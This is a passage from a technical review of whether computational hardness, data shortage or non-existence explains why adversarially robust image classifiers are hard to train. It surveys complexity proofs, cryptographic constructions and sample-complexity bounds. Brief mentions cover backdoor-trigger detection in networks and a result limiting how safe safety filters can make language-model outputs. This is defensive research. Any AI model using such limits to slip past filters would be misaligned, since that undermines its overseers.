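The problem in the theorem is hard because the defender can't change some of the weights, and these make the network evaluate R whatever the defender does. If the defender could change every weight, as people who train image classifiers can, the problem would be trivial, because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the network constant.

Marro and Lombardi note that robust training usually includes a requirement of accuracy, but they make no assumption about it. In his thesis, Marro includes such a requirement by asking for valid parameters that keep the loss below a given limit and make the network locally robust at every genuine input. A quick test determines which inputs are genuine. He proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and that finding the robust parameters with the lowest loss is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

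These results do not answer the objection. A constant network has a high loss on any real task, but the proof uses the special case in which the loss is zero for every θ. The limit on the loss then excludes nothing, and the hardness still comes from the restricted parameters. The thesis therefore shows that an already hard problem stays hard when a loss is included, but not that a loss makes the problem hard when the weights are free.

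With free weights and a real loss, robust training is at least as hard as ordinary training with the same architecture, because ordinary training is the special case in which the perturbation ball around each input x contains only x. This doesn't establish whether robust training is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Wurm studies a related task he calls repair, which is to change at most k parameters of a network so that every input in a given region produces an acceptable output. If the new values come from a finite grid, the task is in Σ₂ᴾ. He conjectures that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete but doesn't prove it.

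The difficulty of robust training also depends on how large the network may be. Suppose that any two training images with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, and that the defender may build a network as large as needed. The network can then store all the training images and give each input the label of the nearest one. An input within ε of a training image is more than ε away from every training image with a different label, so it gets the right label. ReLUs can compute these distances and comparisons, and constructing the network takes polynomial time. The network is accurate and locally robust at every training image, although it may do badly on new ones.

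So neither the "for all" nor the demand for correct labels is enough to make the problem hard. In this example, it becomes hard again only if the network has to be small or generalise to unseen images. Marro and Lombardi's theorem does not address generalisation, because it concerns robustness at an input the defender already has, whereas the recorded failures were measured on test images. Marro's version for all genuine inputs comes closer, but it assumes a quick and exact test of which inputs are genuine, and nobody has such a test for photographs.

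### Ordinary training is hard too

Training a network without robustness is also intractable in the worst case. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) reviews the results. Goel and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding the best weights for a given dataset is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even those with no hidden units. In 2022 Bertschinger and colleagues proved that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected networks with only two inputs and two outputs. The class ∃ℝ includes all of NP and consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

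Polynomials arise because weights multiply one another. In a chain of two units without activation functions, an input of 1 produces the output θ₁θ₂, and each further layer adds another factor. Wurm shows that this multiplication can make a problem hard even without ReLUs or altered inputs. For networks that compute only linear functions, the usual verification questions are easy because each amounts to a linear program. But it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether the weights of such a network can change, within given tolerances, so that its output satisfies certain linear equations. This remains true even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows.

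Networks train well in practice, although no one can guarantee finding their best weights. The hardness theorems are about finding the best weights for arbitrary data, but people who train networks only need good weights for the data they have. Since NP-hardness and ∃ℝ-completeness don't prevent ordinary training from working, Σ₂ᴾ-completeness alone is not a good reason to expect robust training to fail.

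This comparison gives Marro and Lombardi some support, since ordinary training works, robust training disappoints, and only robust training has the extra "for all". But the two tasks also differ in other ways. Robust training may need more data or a larger network, and some tasks may have no robust classifier. In the second formula in the table above, for example, no robust θ exists, and this is easy to see, so computational hardness is not the obstacle.

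Worst-case results also depend heavily on how one frames the problem. Brand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best weights for any constant-size ReLU network in which each hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. They also show how to convert any constant-size architecture into one that their algorithm can train and that is at least as expressive. A hardness theorem for one architecture may therefore not carry over to a slightly different one that can represent the same functions.

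### When the "for all" costs little

The theorem separates robust training from attack only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, and robust training would be easy too. So whenever the gap exists, exact attack is also intractable in the worst case. That attack is the easier of two hard problems doesn't imply that attackers will succeed at it.

Attackers succeed in practice by following gradients, and adversarial training uses the same gradients for the inner problem. Defenders search over parameters with gradient descent, which works for this search in ordinary training. Logical formulas have no such gradients for either problem. This difference weakens the analogy with quantified formulas, though it doesn't prove that gradient descent finds good robust parameters.

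For some classifiers the "for all" disappears altogether. Take a linear classifier that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b, and let y be the true label. If every coordinate may change by at most ε, the worst change lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Robust training then means minimising the average over the data of

L( y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) )

The nested problem is now a single minimisation. With a standard loss such as L(z) = max(0, 1 − z), the objective is convex in w and b, so every local minimum is global, and ordinary software can minimise it efficiently.

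*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a convex version of adversarial training for two-layer networks with polynomial activation functions, whose best solution can be found in polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi themselves mention a 2019 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues for classifiers based on the sign of a quadratic polynomial, which either proves the classifier robust or finds an adversarial example in polynomial time. For any class of networks whose robustness can be checked exactly in polynomial time, the robust-training problem drops from Σ₂ᴾ to NP, the same class as attack.

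Attackers can also face problems of the "there is ... for all" form. Wurm proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a trigger, meaning a setting of certain pixels that forces a given label whatever the rest of the image contains. Each of those pixels takes its value from a finite list. He treats this as the task of someone scanning a network for backdoors, but an attacker who wants one patch that works on all images has to solve the same problem.

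The form of the problem alone doesn't decide who succeeds. Finding one perturbation that fools a network on every image has the same form as the defender's problem, yet researchers reported in 2017 that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. They had relaxed the requirement from all images to most, and defenders do something similar when they report robust accuracy, which is a share of test images and need not be 100%. The complexity of the strict problem doesn't determine how hard these relaxed versions are.

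### Low robustness and overestimated robustness

Even if robust parameters are too hard to find, that could explain low robustness that is accurately reported, such as the 46% of Mądry and colleagues, but not why a researcher would wrongly believe that robust parameters had been found. When Croce and colleagues broke the purification defence, they had the same task as its original evaluators, which was to attack an existing defence. That task involves no search over parameters.

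Most of the defences that Marro and Lombardi list are on the list because an attacker overturned their designers' claims. It also includes the nine inference-time defences that Croce and colleagues tested. The theorem covers only robustness built into a network's parameters during training, so the failure of those nine defences is not evidence for Marro and Lombardi's explanation. They even argue that an inference-time defence can reverse the asymmetry, and they designed one, called Counter-Attack, to prove it.

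Adversarial training also fits the explanation poorly. If defences failed because the nested problem is hard, one would expect those that try to solve it to do worst. Adversarial training tries to solve it more directly than other heuristic defences do, yet Marro's thesis describes it as one of the few that have been consistently effective. Many of the defences that failed had avoided the nested problem and instead hid gradients, looked for statistical traces of tampering or tried to clean up the input.

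Hardness could still contribute indirectly. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, which may push researchers towards less demanding methods that turn out not to work. This is plausible, but it requires only that the nested problem be slow to solve. It would be just as plausible if robust training had an efficient algorithm that took a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

### Typical instances

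The hardness of training explains low robustness only if robust parameters are hard to find for the networks and data that people use in practice. Worst-case hardness does not show this, because a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may still have easy instances, as Wurm remarks. Marro and Lombardi leave average-case results to future work.

Some theorems go beyond the worst case. Wurm describes a 2026 result by Soltanalian on exact verification, which starts from an arbitrary ReLU network and adds a little random noise to every weight and bias. Even then, no verifier that is always right runs in expected polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Hardness can therefore survive small random changes to the weights. But the result concerns verifying a given network, not finding robust parameters, and the noise is added to networks the theorist chooses rather than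 to trained ones.

Similar hardness theorems exist for ordinary training. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) lists several about learning two-layer ReLU networks. According to one, if certain pseudorandom generators exist, learning stays hard even after random noise is added to both the network's parameters and the input distribution. Yet people train ReLU networks successfully. To explain the low robustness of trained classifiers, a theorem would have to show that robust learning is hard on data resembling real data, while ordinary learning on the same data is easy.

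## Learning tasks in which robustness is provably hard to learn

Several papers from 2018 and 2019 prove that robust learning can be hard on data from which ordinary learning is easy. In their tasks, a learner receives random labelled examples and has to classify new ones. A robust classifier exists for each task, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but no efficient algorithm, or none in a broad class, can find it. Unlike Marro and Lombardi's theorem, these results cover generalisation to new inputs. Attacks are also easy in these tasks, so the results don't imply that attackers should fail as often as defenders. The results would explain the fragility of image classifiers if photographs resembled the data in the proofs, which the researchers designed to hide a secret.

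### Two classes concealed in noise

Bubeck and colleagues built their task from two distributions that look almost exactly like Gaussian noise. A small version needs only one number. In class A the number is 1 or −1, with equal probability. In class B it is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The classes never produce the same value, and their closest values, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart. But the averages of the number, its square and its cube are the same in both classes, and the same as for a standard Gaussian:

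| Average of | Gaussian | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

These averages are called moments. The full construction matches the first m moments. It takes the possible values from the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials and blurs each value slightly. The classes then lie about 1/√m apart.

The next step is to hide the number in n-dimensional space. Along one secret direction, an input's coordinate comes from A or B. Along every perpendicular direction, its coordinate is Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret direction can classify an input by measuring its coordinate there. Someone who measures along another direction, at an angle with cosine c to the secret one, finds that the two classes have the same first three moments and that their fourth moments differ by only 2c⁴. In 10,000 dimensions, c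 is typically about 0.01 for a random direction, so the difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Detecting it would take on the order of 10¹⁷ examples.

A better algorithm could still find the direction from a polynomial number of examples by estimating all the fourth-order averages at once. Bubeck and colleagues therefore let m grow as a small power of n, so that the first visible difference shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in n. Matching more moments brings the classes closer together, so the construction uses k secret directions instead of one, which increases the distance to about √(k/m). A classifier that knows these directions can tolerate Euclidean perturbations of any chosen constant size, although the inputs have length about √n.

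So far, even ordinary learning is hard, so the last step adds a coordinate that is 0 for class A and a tiny number ρ for class B. A linear classifier can now determine the label from this coordinate. But an attacker who may change the input by more than ρ can erase the difference, so a robust classifier has to rely on the secret directions.

### What the statistical query bound covers

The hardness proof applies to statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function q of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the average of q over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. It never sees an individual example. With real data, answering T such queries takes about T/τ² examples.

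The proof uses a very large family of possible sets of secret directions, nearly at right angles to one another. For any one query, only a tiny fraction of these sets give an average noticeably different from that of pure noise. For the rest, both classes produce the same answer as noise, so the learner finds out almost nothing. The number of queries it needs therefore grows exponentially in a power of n, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small. A learner with unlimited computing time would need only about n examples.

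Statistical query algorithms include logistic regression, support vector machines and, to the extent that its steps follow average gradients, stochastic gradient descent. Most defences train networks by gradient descent, so the restriction to such algorithms is not a serious weakness here. The bound also doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, which is an advantage over NP-hardness.

The statistical query model leaves out algorithms that exploit individual examples, and these can be far more powerful. Suppose each example is a string of n bits, labelled by whether the sum of a secret subset of them is odd or even. A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it from little more than n examples. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for any problem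 with exponential statistical query hardness, except problems that reduce to linear equations of this kind. Their own task involves real numbers, so they believed no efficient algorithm could solve it. They could not prove this, even for simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification.

### A label and a pseudorandom string

Proving hardness for all efficient algorithms requires assuming that some problem is hard. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) takes this assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

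Suppose a generator stretches 100 bits to 200, and each input has 201 bits. The first bit is the label. If it is 1, the other 200 bits are an output of the generator. If it is 0, they are random. The attacker may flip up to ten bits.

A learner quickly learns to output the first bit, which always equals the label, so it classifies every unaltered input correctly. The attacker then sets the first bit to 0 on every input. A classifier can now infer the label only from whether the string came from the generator, so an efficient classifier that did noticeably better than chance would break the generator.

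A robust classifier still exists. It ignores the first bit and labels the input "1" if the rest is within ten bits of any possible output. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ strings, and a random string has less than a 0.2% chance of lying within 20 bits of an output. So even after ten flips, hardly any random string comes within ten bits of an output. But the classifier may have to compare each input with about 10³⁰ strings.

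In this version, robust classifiers exist but none is efficient, so nobody could run one even if someone supplied it. Bubeck and colleagues recognised that their original list of four possibilities had missed this one. To make learning the obstacle, they turned to a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that lets its owner recognise the outputs quickly.

They chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose key is a pair of prime numbers p and q. The product N = pq is public. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, always choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25 and 16, because dividing 9², 25² and 16² by 77 leaves remainders 4, 9 and 25. The output therefore begins 1, 1, 0. Someone who knows p and q can compute these roots quickly. For anyone else, telling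 the output from random bits is as hard as telling squares modulo N from certain non-squares, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for large N.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that this task has an efficient classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves, but their argument doesn't establish that. Counting strings, as above, shows that a very robust classifier exists, and the key provides an efficient classifier for unaltered inputs, but the two need not be the same classifier. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed this gap in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. The owner of the key needs one long number in the input to be intact. If the attacker has flipped some of its bits, the owner has to try every possible correction. There are 2,000 ways to flip one bit of a 2,000-bit number, but more than 10¹⁴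 ways to flip five. Degwekar and colleagues knew of no efficient method for correcting more than a constant number of flips, and traced the difficulty to open problems in number theory.

### Codes that undo the attacker's changes

They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some of its bits have flipped. Their simplest task uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which assigns a random-looking bit to every string x. Nobody can efficiently predict these bits without the key k. The examples are:

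class 0: ( 0, Encode(x, F_k(x)) )

class 1: ( 1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)) )

Someone who has the key decodes the message, computes F_k(x) and compares it with the bit that came with x. This works even if the attacker flips an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key can again rely on the first bit until the attacker erases it. The learner would then have to predict F_k on strings it has never seen.

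This task requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Almost all of modern cryptography depends on that assumption. But the perturbation has little to do with the difficulty, because F_k is hard to learn with or without an attacker. The first bit just hides this until someone removes it.

A second task, based on a problem called learning parity with noise, has no such bit. Class 0 is a linear code, a set of bit strings in which certain groups of bits must each have an even sum. Class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, Gaussian elimination recovers the code and separates the classes. But Gaussian elimination fails when the data contain errors, so an attacker can defeat it by flipping a few bits at random.

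The robust classifier uses a secret set of short checks, each on a small, odd number of bits. Strings of class 0 pass all of them. Flipping every bit changes an odd number of bits in each check, so strings of class 1 fail all of them. For example, with inputs of 28,800 bits and 3,600 checks on 19 bits each, almost certainly no bit is in more than 19 checks, so an attacker who flips 60 bits changes at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 results. A string of class 0 then fails at most 1,140 checks and a string of class 1 fails at least 2,460, so a majority vote classifies both correctly. (The paper misprints the threshold for the vote as the total number of checks instead of half of it, which would make the classifier always answer "0".) A learner can easily find long checks, but these involve about half of all the bits, and a few random flips make their results useless.

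These numbers illustrate the vote but are too small for security. The hardness assumption is about how the difficulty of decoding grows with the size of the code, in the average case of random codes and random errors. Decoding arbitrary linear codes is NP-hard, but nobody has proved that the random version is too.

### Any hard learning problem will do

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) construct, without cryptography, tasks in which robustness is hard to learn. They start with any learning problem that is hard in the standard sense, meaning that no efficient algorithm reliably finds an accurate classifier for every target function in some class. They then copy each bit of the input 2k + 1 times and append the label. With k = 1, the input 101 with label 0 becomes 111 000 111 0.

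An ordinary learner can read the last bit, but an attacker may flip that bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. A robust classifier exists, because a majority vote within each block undoes up to k flips. But an efficient algorithm for robust learning would also solve the original problem efficiently, which is assumed to be impossible.

Except for the parity task, all of these constructions combine a hard learning problem with a giveaway that an attacker can remove. They prove that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but they do so by making ordinary learning artificially easy. They don't show that small perturbations turn an easy problem into a hard one. The parity task does show this, because the attacker's random flips create the difficulty.

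### Whether hardness implies cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose some classifier is robust on at least 90% of the inputs in each class, but one fixed, efficient attack keeps the accuracy of every efficiently learned classifier at 60% or less. The robust classifier can tell the two classes apart even after this attack alters the examples, so the two distributions of altered examples must be very different, yet no efficient algorithm can learn to tell them apart. By a standard result in cryptography, such a pair of distributions yields a one-way function if an efficient algorithm can generate samples from both. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task is a new source of cryptography.

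Such a task may come close to providing public-key encryption, which lets people send secret messages without sharing a key first. This requires that the learner can generate new examples, as it can in the parity task. To send a bit, 0 or 1, the sender generates an example of that class and applies the attack to it. The recipient recovers the bit with the robust classifier. For a naturally occurring task, however, the recipient may have no way to obtain that classifier.

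Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find one, and researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet. This is the fourth possibility on Bubeck and colleagues' list.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the theorem supports it only under conditions that may not hold for photographs. One condition is that a single attack works against every learned classifier, whereas common attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the particular network they target. If every efficiently trained network had adversarial examples, but each network had different ones, robust learning would still be hard in the sense that matters to defenders, but the theorem wouldn't apply. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't know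 whether this weaker condition also implies cryptography.

The converse also requires that an efficient algorithm can generate the examples. Degwekar and colleagues describe another task in which a completely irregular function replaces F_k. They show without any cryptographic assumption that no efficient classifier is robust on this task, but generating its examples is infeasible. If the converse didn't require efficient generation, this task would prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Photographs come from cameras, not algorithms, although modern image generators might be a close enough substitute.

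The construction by Gourdeau and colleagues needs only a problem that is hard to learn. They note that researchers believe this assumption is too weak to yield one-way functions. In such a problem, each algorithm may fail on a different target function, whereas the converse needs a single source of tasks on which all efficient algorithms fail. So robust learning could be hard for some class of tasks without yielding a cipher.

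### Gaps in other problems

A computational-statistical gap is the difference between what the data determine and what an efficient algorithm can find. Such gaps are common. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) gives evidence of one in estimating an average from partly corrupted data. Robustness to this kind of corruption is different from robustness to altered test inputs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that most results of this kind assume that some other problem is hard, and recommends reading them critically.

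Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) studies random projections, which compress data while roughly preserving distances. These projections must badly distort the distances between some pairs of points, but under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient adversary can find those pairs. The paper uses this to build a new kind of hash function. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) applies the same principle to a classifier, but leaves open whether it could work for images.

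Some recent results on robust classification are encouraging. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, though the bound does not cover computing time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes a computationally efficient 2025 algorithm that learns a nearly robust classifier almost as accurate as the best halfspace (a classifier with a flat boundary), but there is an obstacle to extending its technique to broader classes. Robust learning is therefore not always hard, and whether it is hard for photographs depends on their structure.

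### Whether photographs resemble these tasks

Bubeck and colleagues considered proving a similar hardness result for natural distributions the most important open problem for their thesis. They expected this to be difficult, partly because nobody agrees on what the distribution of natural images is.

The best evidence for a resemblance comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person; a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". Yet a fresh network trained on these photographs classified ordinary test photographs far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It could only have learned this from the alterations,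 so they must contain patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They play the same role as the extra coordinate in the constructions. They indicate the label, ordinary training picks them up, and an attacker can change them without altering what a person sees. This explains well why ordinary networks are fragile.

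But the comparison also requires the rest of the image to be hard to learn from, and another of their experiments suggests that it is not. They used an adversarially trained network to make a version of the training images that kept mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, so a network can still learn from photographs that have lost most of their non-robust features. In the generator task, by contrast, deleting the first bit from the training data would not help, because the remaining string is indistinguishable from noise.

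The record of adversarial training also fits the constructions poorly. On the constructed tasks, attacks reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 46%. The constructions can be made to fit this or any other figure by supposing that only some photographs resemble the constructed tasks. For example, if 40% of photographs had robust features that are easy to learn and the rest looked like noise once attacked, an efficient learner would get 40% right plus a tenth of the remaining 60%, which is 46%. Because the proportions can be adjusted to match any result, a better defence could not refute this explanation.

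The attacks in the constructions also differ from those on image classifiers, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier and only has to erase a coordinate or flip random bits. Image classifiers tolerate random noise far better than adversarial changes of the same size, and nobody knows of a fixed small perturbation that defeats every network, including networks trained to resist it. Because their attacks are so simple, the constructions can't explain why researchers overestimate robustness. Erasing the first bit would immediately show that a defence on the generator task had failed, but the flaw in the purification defence with a published robust accuracy of 51.02% was much harder to notice.

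A more basic difficulty is that all these theorems concern families of tasks in which each task has its own secret. If a single fixed task has an efficient robust classifier, it also has a fast learning algorithm, which ignores the data and outputs that classifier. We may not know which algorithm this is, but because it exists, CIFAR-10 alone can't be hard in the theorems' sense. To apply the theorems to images, one would have to specify the family of tasks that photographs belong to and the secret that varies between tasks.

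Human vision is the most familiar objection. Bubeck and colleagues count it as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, though people also make mistakes. It is also evidence that running such a classifier is computationally feasible, since a brain recognises a picture in a fraction of a second.

Human vision is stronger evidence that efficient robust classifiers exist than that they are easy to learn. The constructed tasks have such classifiers too, but using them requires a key. People start with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and evolution may have done most of the search for a robust classifier. If so, people are born with much of something like the key, whereas a network that starts from random weights has to find it from labelled photographs alone.

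## Whether existence, data or model size is the limit instead

Unlimited computing time might not be enough to produce robust image classifiers. A robust classifier for photographs may not exist, finding one may take more images than anyone has, or today's networks may be too small. Theorems support each of these explanations under suitable assumptions. Experiments on CIFAR-10 point mainly to a shortage of data. But image generators produced much of the extra data that has raised robust accuracy, so computation helped to supply it.

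### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, a region that fills half the space lies close to almost everything outside it. This effect, known as concentration of measure, could make adversarial examples unavoidable. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applied it to images that a smooth generator g makes from lists of Gaussian random numbers. Suppose a classifier gives half of these images one label and half the other. However it divides them, at least 95% of the lists whose images get one label lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 of a list whose image gets the other. That is a small change, since a list of 10,000 such numbers has a Euclidean length of about 100. If g magnifies distances by at most a factor of L, the two images are at most 2L apart. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that some perturbations transfer well between accurate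 classifiers.

Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with the pixels directly. They treated an image as a point in a cube whose n coordinates run from 0 to 1, and considered a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

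1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is more than 99%. In a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each by less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result that an arbitrarily small average change per pixel becomes enough as the dimension grows, provided that U stays bounded. But if a class uses only half of the brightness range in each of 3,072 coordinates, it fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, while two random images from such a class are typically about 11 apart. Real photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

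The argument is also weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. If a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than ½, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can change its answer on only about 6% of uniformly distributed images, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that proving adversarial examples exist in the cube seems inherently harder under this norm.

### Evidence from photographs and people

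Researchers have estimated how concentrated real images are. Concentration makes a classifier that errs on 5% of images vulnerable only if every region containing 5% of the images lies close to a large share of the rest. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) looked for exceptions among regions with a flat boundary and concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image benchmarks tested. A robust classifier may therefore exist for these benchmarks, but the result doesn't show how to train one whose errors fall in a region far from most other images.

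Image classes are also far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) found that even the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by about 0.21, or 54 brightness steps, in at least one coordinate. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 steps can't make either image look like the other, so some classifier labels every training image correctly however the attacker changes it within that limit. A finite set of images can't show whether a robust classifier exists for all photographs, but the measurement rules out the simplest reason why one might not, which is that the classes overlap.

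The concentration arguments apply to every classifier, including a person. If they held for photographs at the usual radii, tiny changes to most photographs would alter what people see in them. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that fitting real images may require a prohibitively large L in the model of Fawzi and colleagues, in which case the two images in the argument could be far apart.

People are not perfectly robust either. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% at ε = 8/255, because some of the altered images no longer show their original class. The study was small, but it suggests no classifier can reach 100% at this radius. That limit doesn't explain why Mądry and colleagues got only 46%.

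*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter can't make all of a language model's outputs strictly safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Such a filter must also leave some borderline prompts unchanged. This proof doesn't rely on computational hardness. It assumes that the prompts form a connected space, and it doesn't cover safety training or filters that reject prompts outright.

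### Learning from two Gaussian clouds

A robust classifier may exist but take more data to find than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Class +1 is centred on an unknown vector θ and class −1 on −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Each coordinate is too noisy to identify the class reliably on its own, but all 10,000 together reveal it.

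A learner with a single example of class +1 can use its coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier. A new input of class +1 then has an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.1, while the true coordinates have size 1. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

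Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights:

| Examples | Average size of weights | Score before attack | Score after attack | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 10,000 | −200 | 2,550 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 10,000 | 4,600 | 1,350 |

With four examples, the classifier withstands the attack on more than 99.9% of inputs. The additional data barely improves ordinary accuracy, which was already nearly perfect, but it removes the useless weights that the attacker exploited.

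Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner needs this extra data, whatever its computing power. When σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary learning. Against ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, about ε²√d examples are enough for robust learning, but with fewer than about ε²√d / log d, every learner does little better than guessing. The proof uses a single fixed perturbation for each class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier.

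The gap can vanish when the data have a different form. In a second model, every coordinate of an input is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a learner that rounds first can manage with one example. MNIST digits are similar, since most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an ordinary MNIST network, it became nearly as robust as the best networks of the time at ε = 0.1. Success on MNIST is therefore poor evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

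### Small and large data requirements

Bubeck and colleagues replied that robust learning never needs many examples if the set F of candidate classifiers is limited. Suppose F contains a perfectly robust classifier. A learner with unlimited time can test every classifier in F on n examples from each class and all their perturbations, then keep one that makes no mistakes. A classifier that fails on more than 5% of the inputs in some class passes this test with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. The chance that any such classifier passes is therefore at most |F| · 0.95ⁿ, which is small once n is somewhat larger than log|F| / 0.05.

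Their general theorem allows for a best classifier that has some robust error δ, and for a learner that accepts an additional error δ′. The number of examples is then proportional to

(δ + δ′) / δ′² · log|F|

The task with the Gaussian clouds has about 2ᵈ possible centres. If d = 3,072, log|F| is about 2,129, so about 42,000 examples from each class are enough for a robust error of 5%. This upper bound is loose, since the learner of Schmidt and colleagues needs only about ε²√d examples.

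The bound is much less reassuring for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. The same calculation then gives more than 400 million examples from each class, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Learning theory gives similarly large numbers for ordinary training, which succeeds with far fewer examples, so the bound doesn't prove that robust training needs this many. Still, "few examples" in the theorem can mean more than anyone has.

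Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which log|F| is itself exponential. Each input has d − 1 random coordinates, each 1 or −1, and an arbitrary function φ of these coordinates determines the label. As in the computational hardness proofs, a tiny final coordinate also reveals the label until an attacker erases it, so only a robust classifier has to learn φ.

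With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives d = 23. The other coordinates then have 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, because φ is arbitrary and its values there can't be inferred from its values on the training set. Robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists.

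The obstacle here is missing data, which no amount of computing can replace. Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on how much data is needed. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is almost always robust if the number of training images is exponential in d. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius, their formula gives about 10⁴⁶²⁵ images.

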